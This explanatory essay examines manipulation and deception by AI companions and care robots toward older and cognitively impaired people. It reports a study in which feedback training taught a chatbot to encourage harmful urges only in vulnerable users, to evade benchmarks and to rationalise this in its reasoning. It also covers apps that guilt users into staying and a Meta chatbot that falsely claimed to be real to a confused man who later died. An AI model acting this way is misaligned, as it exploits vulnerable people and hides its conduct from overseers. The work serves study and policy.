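An independent outcome check measures the result without relying on the robot or on the user's answers to it, but it has to measure the right result. In the medicine example, a weekly count would show 66 tablets gone with single reminders and 76 with repeated ones, because each double dose uses two tablets. The count would show that many of the 95 acknowledgements were false, but it would also make repeated reminders look better. Someone would need to check each dated compartment to find the double doses. If the company then trained the robot to empty compartments on time, the company would need another check that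 the user had swallowed the tablets.

Trials with people can reveal errors that simulation scores don't show. *Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020) tested simulated care robots on eight volunteers in virtual reality headsets. One robot arm succeeded in 46% of trials with simulated people but only 16% with the volunteers, and it sometimes moved away from the volunteers. The simulated people had fixed heights and didn't vary in how they bent at the waist.

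After the team trained the robots on more varied bodies, that arm's success with volunteers rose to 37%, although its scores in simulation barely changed. Bathing still never met the 30% standard. The volunteers were able-bodied and aged 19 to 24, so feeding a person with dementia who pulls away from the spoon would be a much harder test.

A second AI system is a weaker check. *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (Garg, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adapted a chatbot for carers aged 18 to 25. An AI judge rated its replies better than the original model's in 85% of comparisons. But in a study with 90 young carers, users of the adapted version were more likely to find it too brief and too focused on advice, with little emotional support.

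To reduce sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose penalising models during training for agreeing with false beliefs. This requires software that can reliably recognise such agreement, and in dementia care it would also have to recognise when agreement is kind. Instructions to the model can also help. Aquilina and colleagues found that telling models to look for a delusion, and how to respond to one, reduced their support for delusions, while telling them to assess the user's distress before replying did not. However, the most vulnerable models were also unreliable at spotting delusions.

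For medicines, a fixed limit may be the best protection, because it rules out the harmful policy no matter how well that policy scores. The robot could remind the woman once and, if she doesn't answer, message her daughter. In the invented example, 30 of every 100 reminders go unanswered, so with two doses a day the daughter would get about four messages a week. She would have to be willing to deal with them.

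## Manipulation of lonely and cognitively impaired users

Limiting a robot to one reminder prevents nagging, but even a single sentence can pressure someone unfairly. Suppose a robot is meant to get a widow with mild cognitive impairment to take a short walk each morning. If it tells her that walking keeps her legs strong and that the rain has stopped, it is encouraging her, because it gives her true information to weigh. She can look out of the window, consider how her knees feel and say no.

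A robot could also keep asking a woman with memory loss to take a morning walk until she agrees. This is ordinary nagging if she remembers refusing, annoying but easy to recognise, but if she forgets each refusal, every request is new to her. Suppose she agrees to one request in five. Asking up to eight times would then get her out on about 83% of mornings (1 − 0.8⁸) instead of 20%, although she is no keener on walking. The extra walks come from her memory loss, so this schedule is manipulative even if its designer only meant it to be persistent. It would be fairer for the robot to treat a refusal as lasting until the next day.

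Finally, the robot could tell her that it will be sad if she stays indoors. A granddaughter might say the same, but she would really be sad, and the widow might reasonably go for a walk to please her. The robot's reason is false, and it works only if the widow is kind or lonely enough to act on it. There is little harm if she knows the reason is false and laughs, but if she believes it and goes out with a sore hip, the robot has manipulated her.

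Walking may be good for her, and she may have agreed to it as a goal, but that doesn't mean she agreed to every method of getting her to walk, such as having the robot act sad. She could agree to the method too, by telling her family while she still understands the choice that she wants the robot to make her feel guilty, but few people are likely to ask for that.

The distinction is harder to apply in severe dementia, because the person may not be able to weigh any reason. A carer might put on a favourite march to get someone moving. This bypasses argument but involves no falsehood, and the person can enjoy the music without getting up. Playing the march seems acceptable in a way that invented sadness doesn't.

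### Robots that start the conversation

ElliQ often speaks without waiting for a question. Dor Skuler, who heads the company that makes it, told Oitzman and Demaitre that good healthcare providers are proud of contacting patients once a month, whereas "we do it 45 times a day". That is about once every 21 minutes over 16 waking hours. Small puts the figure at 30 times a day.

The argument for having the device speak first is that isolated people often don't start conversations. Someone who is depressed may not have the energy, and someone with a poor memory may forget that the device can talk. A speaker that waits for a command could sit silent for weeks in the homes of the people who need it most. Kim Ji-hee, the head of the Hyodol company, told AFP that her interviews with older people revealed the pain of having nobody to tell when something upsetting or joyful happens. A doll that asks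 about their day gives them a chance to talk about it.

This is a good argument, but the evidence for it is thin. In a company survey, 93% of ElliQ users said it helped reduce their loneliness, and the company says that 60% of users in its wellness programme met or exceeded their health goals. Neither figure separates the effect of unprompted conversation from everything else the robot does. A better test would give half the users a version that speaks only when spoken to. The planned LOVOT trial has a similar design, comparing an active robot with the same robot sitting still.

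*Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the code of ethics of ElliQ's maker, which sets some limits. According to the code, users often trust and follow the robot's unprompted recommendations, so the user's wishes should govern these "when possible". The code also forbids using the relationship to sell people extra products and limits how many times a day the robot may approach its user. The robot must never claim to be human, and if it detects that the user is confused about this, it is supposed to remind them that it is a robot.

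These rules are sensible, and the ban on selling removes one of the most obvious motives for manipulation. But the code doesn't state the daily limit, and "when possible" gives the company wide discretion. Skuler and one co-author work for the company, and the paper analyses documents without testing whether the robot follows them. The company describes ElliQ as a "digital granddaughter" that nudges people to book annual health checks. Most people would benefit from the check, but an insurer that paid for the robot might want the visit for its own reasons. If it does, the user should know.

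How ElliQ responds to a refusal matters more than how often it approaches the user. Anthony Niemiec can tell his ElliQ to leave him alone for a while. If a user with dementia turns away or says "not now", the robot should also leave them alone for a while.

Hyodol is a harder case because its requests are emotional. The doll tells its owner that it loves her and asks her to share snacks with it, although it cannot eat. Kim designed it as a grandchild that loves its users unconditionally. Most of these requests do the owner no harm, and holding a doll's hand may be comforting. A request to share a snack could even help a widow who has been skipping lunch, though it could harm someone with diabetes or trouble swallowing.

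As with the doll's greeting, whether these requests manipulate the owner depends on what she believes and what they get her to do. A pat on the head seems harmless whatever she believes. Kim could keep the greeting's warmth without the guilt by having the doll ask where its owner has been and whom she met, instead of asking to come along next time.

### A chatbot that learned whom to manipulate

People wrote Hyodol's scripted lines and can change them. But a language model trained on its users' reactions could learn to manipulate without anyone writing a manipulative line. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using small models that are now well out of date.

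The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to be safe. The model talked to simulated users, who gave its replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. They then trained the model to produce more of what earned approval and repeated the process several times. In one setting, the user told a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as a wish to take drugs again.

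A second language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the users' backgrounds. The researchers asked it to imply that some users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. These "gameable" users gave a thumbs up when the chatbot encouraged the harmful urge. The others came across as independent, and they rewarded good advice.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. The result held when the backgrounds no longer described the gameable users as gullible, so the model could identify them from other cues.

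A simplified calculation shows why a few vulnerable users are enough to affect what a chatbot learns. Suppose 98 of 100 users prefer good advice, the 2 vulnerable users prefer harmful encouragement, and each user gives one point for the reply they prefer and none for the other. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice scores 98, and one that gives everyone harmful encouragement scores 2. A chatbot that can tell the users apart and gives each the reply they prefer scores 100. It gets the last two points only by treating the vulnerable users differently, so training keeps rewarding that difference however few of them there are.

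This is worrying in dementia care because the cues are easy to detect. Someone who asks the same question three times, loses track of a story or mentions a dead husband as if he were alive reveals that they probably won't check an answer carefully.

Public tests for toxicity and sycophancy did not reveal the manipulation. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. An average over all users would also hide the manipulation. If all users talked to a robot equally often, and it manipulated 2% of them in half of their conversations, only 1% of all conversations would be affected.

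Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the behaviour. Adding ordinary safety data to the training, even when it made up three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's test scores, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in one setting, a chatbot that had been lying about failed bookings stopped lying and began talking users out of booking.

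The models could also write out their reasoning before replying. There, they nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user's wellbeing, so a company that read the reasoning might be reassured.

The users were simulated, and the researchers built some of them to reward bad advice. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in products. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. Training over longer conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and didn't make the harm noticeably worse. There is no public evidence that a companion robot has learned to target its owner in this way, and a robot that isn't trained on its users' approval has no such incentive.

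A manufacturer could check for this manipulation by running each test conversation twice, once with a simulated user who is alert and once with the same user showing signs of confusion. If the robot flatters the confused user more or pushes harder for their agreement, it is treating impaired users differently. Some differences, such as shorter sentences, would be welcome, so someone who knows dementia care should compare the two versions.

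### Apps that make it hard to say goodbye

Commercial chatbots that offer friendship or romance already use emotional pressure. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how such apps respond when a user says goodbye. It defines a message as emotionally manipulative if it comes after the user has clearly signalled that they want to leave, invokes a specific emotion, and tries to override the user's wish to leave by exploiting emotional vulnerability.

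They first checked that people do say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and it was above half in some of the longest conversations. They then audited six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two researchers sorted the companions' replies to the goodbyes.

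Five of the six apps used manipulative replies in an average of 37.4% of farewells, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did, which lowers the average across all six to about 31%. Flourish's result shows that a companion app can let people leave without manipulating them.

In the main experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of the same replies, except that the neutral goodbye was blander, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

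| Reply to the user's goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Surprise that they are leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| A plea that the chatbot needs them | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| A demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Pretending to grab their arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

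The hint worked best and didn't make people more likely to want to quit, so customers may punish a company for crude manipulation but not for the most effective kind. But the effects were small in absolute terms. The paper describes an increase in messages of up to 14 times, while the hint kept people for only about 82 extra seconds.

People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic. Many people also stayed out of politeness. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found courteous replies in about 43% of them, while three quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to leave. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

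Some older people probably took part, because two of the samples were recruited to represent the American population. But the average ages were between 42 and 46, and the paper gives no results by age and doesn't mention dementia. Appeals to guilt had no detectable effect in these one-off chats with an unfamiliar chatbot. That may not hold for a doll that someone has lived with for two years. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that guilt-based tactics could be stronger in much longer or more intimate relationships.

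A person with dementia might be more vulnerable to manipulation because she forgets that she was about to leave, or less vulnerable because she forgets the hint meant to keep her there. Nobody has tested this. The 2025 paper *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* argues that loneliness can make people more susceptible to AI companions built to foster dependence. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure it.

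Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond farewells. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes "relationship-based" deceptive patterns in AI companions and reports that companies are finding ways to charge for the interaction they encourage. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites the DarkBench benchmark, in which roughly half of conversations across 14 language models showed manipulative design. Another benchmark, *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025), has 401 examples for testing whether software can detect manipulation. Fixed examples like these are useful for catching crude tactics, but they could easily miss a model that manipulates only a few users.

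*AI Watchdog* studies interfaces in which a second AI agent watches for manipulation and helps the user resist it. The paper also points out that warnings are limited because people who recognise a manipulative design still report that it influences them. A warning would help even less if the user forgot it or couldn't follow it. For a companion robot, it would be simpler to remove the manipulative tactic, for example by having the robot say goodbye and stop talking when its owner says goodbye.

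### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

The best-documented case of a chatbot misleading a cognitively impaired older man did not involve a robot. Horwitz (2025) reconstructed it from family interviews and the chat transcript in the Reuters investigation *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, had a stroke in 2017. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, had booked a dementia screening, but the first appointment was three months away.

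On Facebook Messenger he messaged "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot with the persona of an older sister. The chatbot soon became flirtatious. He told it that he had had a stroke and was confused. He had raised the idea of a visit himself, at first addressing the chatbot as a sister. When it professed romantic feelings, he suggested that they wait and meet first, and it proposed meeting that weekend. He repeatedly asked whether it was real. It assured him that it was, and gave him a New York address and a door code.

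On 25 March 2025 he packed a suitcase to go and see her. Linda hid his phone, their daughter tried to talk him out of it, and their son called the police, who said they couldn't stop him. He fell near a car park while hurrying to the station in the dark, injuring his head and neck. He died on 28 March.

The chat contained signs that Billie was artificial. A notice at the top stated that AI generated the messages, but the first few replies pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under the name, next to the blue tick Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic. Wongbandue still asked the chatbot directly whether it was real, and it gave him a false answer.

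The case shows that a written label can fail to protect an impaired person, especially when the chatbot contradicts it, and that a worried family can do little once the person believes the chatbot. His daughter, Julie, thought he would probably have given up the trip if the chatbot hadn't claimed to be real.

This case doesn't show how often this happens, or that Meta's chatbot singled him out because he was impaired. Four months later, the chatbot was still flirting with a Reuters reporter and suggesting dates. Meta's internal rules did not bar chatbots from claiming to be real or proposing meetings. Meta declined to comment on the death. After questions from Reuters, it removed rules that allowed romantic conversations with children but kept those that allowed them with adults.

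The owner of a companion robot can see that it is a machine on the table, so an invitation to meet it in New York would make little sense. But the robot is also in the room all day and can start talking when someone is tired or upset, which could make manipulation easier. ElliQ's rule against claiming to be human directly addresses the lie in this case. Linda Wongbandue said she could see a use for digital companions if they helped people her age out of a slump, but she objected to the romance.

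Most other reports about older people and artificial personas describe something simpler than a chatbot. The Star's *China grandma falls in love with AI-generated ‘bossy president’* (2026) describes an 84-year-old woman in China, Zhang Yulan, who fell in love with an AI-generated "bossy president", watched videos of virtual people for ten hours a day, and bought overpriced goods from the character's online shop. Republic World's *84-Year-Old Chinese Woman Falls for AI Boyfriend* adds that her granddaughter complained to the consumer protection authorities. Vice describes a 75-year-old man, Jiang, who asked his wife for a divorce because of an AI-generated woman whose affectionate messages were prewritten. His children talked him out of it by explaining how the technology worked.

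These two cases look more like traditional romance fraud with personas that are cheaper to produce. They are still relevant to robots because they show that a persona can influence a lonely person without being clever or even interactive. The danger is also not limited to older users. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) covers a lawsuit over the death of a 36-year-old man.

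### What the law prohibits

The most directly relevant ban is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which since February 2025 has prohibited AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone. The company doesn't have to intend this, since the ban covers a system's effects as well as its objectives. For a large company, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

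The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban give the example of a robot for older people that forces them into activities against their free choice and seriously damages their mental health. The widow's robot would probably fall short of that. One false remark about being sad may be manipulative, but the result is hard to call significant harm. If a doll's greetings gradually stopped its owner from going out, the harm could be serious enough, but somebody would have to notice it and show that the doll caused it. Under the Act's preamble, the ban also shouldn't affect lawful medical treatment, including physical rehabilitation with the consent of the patient or a legal representative.

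Since August 2026, the Act has also required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Under its preamble, providers should take account of age and disability when the system is meant for vulnerable groups. A maker of dementia robots therefore can't assume that a resident will recognise the robot as an AI system just because an engineer would.

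China has gone further in regulating the relationship between user and AI. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users. The draft prohibited companies from designing services to replace social contact or induce dependence. It also required emotional companions to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to let them leave easily, which would rule out most of the farewell tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found.

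The draft told providers to help older users name an emergency contact and to notify that person if the user's life, health or property was at risk. It also prohibited services that simulate an older user's relatives. This could stop a fraudster from imitating a son, but it might also stop a family from giving a widow a simulation of her husband, based on recordings, that she enjoys. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a Hyodol-style doll, which plays a grandchild without copying a real one. Regulators can change a draft before adopting it, so a maker would need to check these provisions against the final text.

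Fortune (2026) reported in August that some users had responded to the new rules by deleting their apps in protest or trying to move their chat histories elsewhere to revive a virtual partner. One 22-year-old said that not everyone has enough support to turn to in real life. Her point also applies to isolated older people, and a rule that suddenly removes a companion can cause the kind of distress it was meant to prevent.

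New York's law on AI companions has been in force since November 2025. It covers systems that simulate a continuing human-like relationship by remembering the user, holding personal conversations and asking unprompted questions about emotions. ElliQ seems to fit that description well. Operators must tell users at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they aren't communicating with a human. The opening notice is required at most once a day. Operators also need a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts.

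California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires a notice only if a "reasonable person" would be misled into thinking that the companion was human. This test works poorly for dementia, because the people most likely to be misled no longer have a reasonable person's judgement. The law exempts simple voice assistants, but not ones that sustain a relationship or are likely to provoke emotional responses. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law's extra protections, such as regular reminders to take a break, apply to children. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits*, reports that both states passed further AI laws in October 2026, again to protect children.

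Neither state's notice would necessarily have saved Wongbandue. His chat began with a notice, and the whole conversation was only about a thousand words long, so a three-hour reminder might never have appeared. He would have been helped more by a rule requiring companion chatbots to answer truthfully whenever a user asks whether they are real, and to stop proposing meetings that cannot take place. Users wouldn't have to remember a warning, and a regulator could test compliance by asking a chatbot whether it is real.
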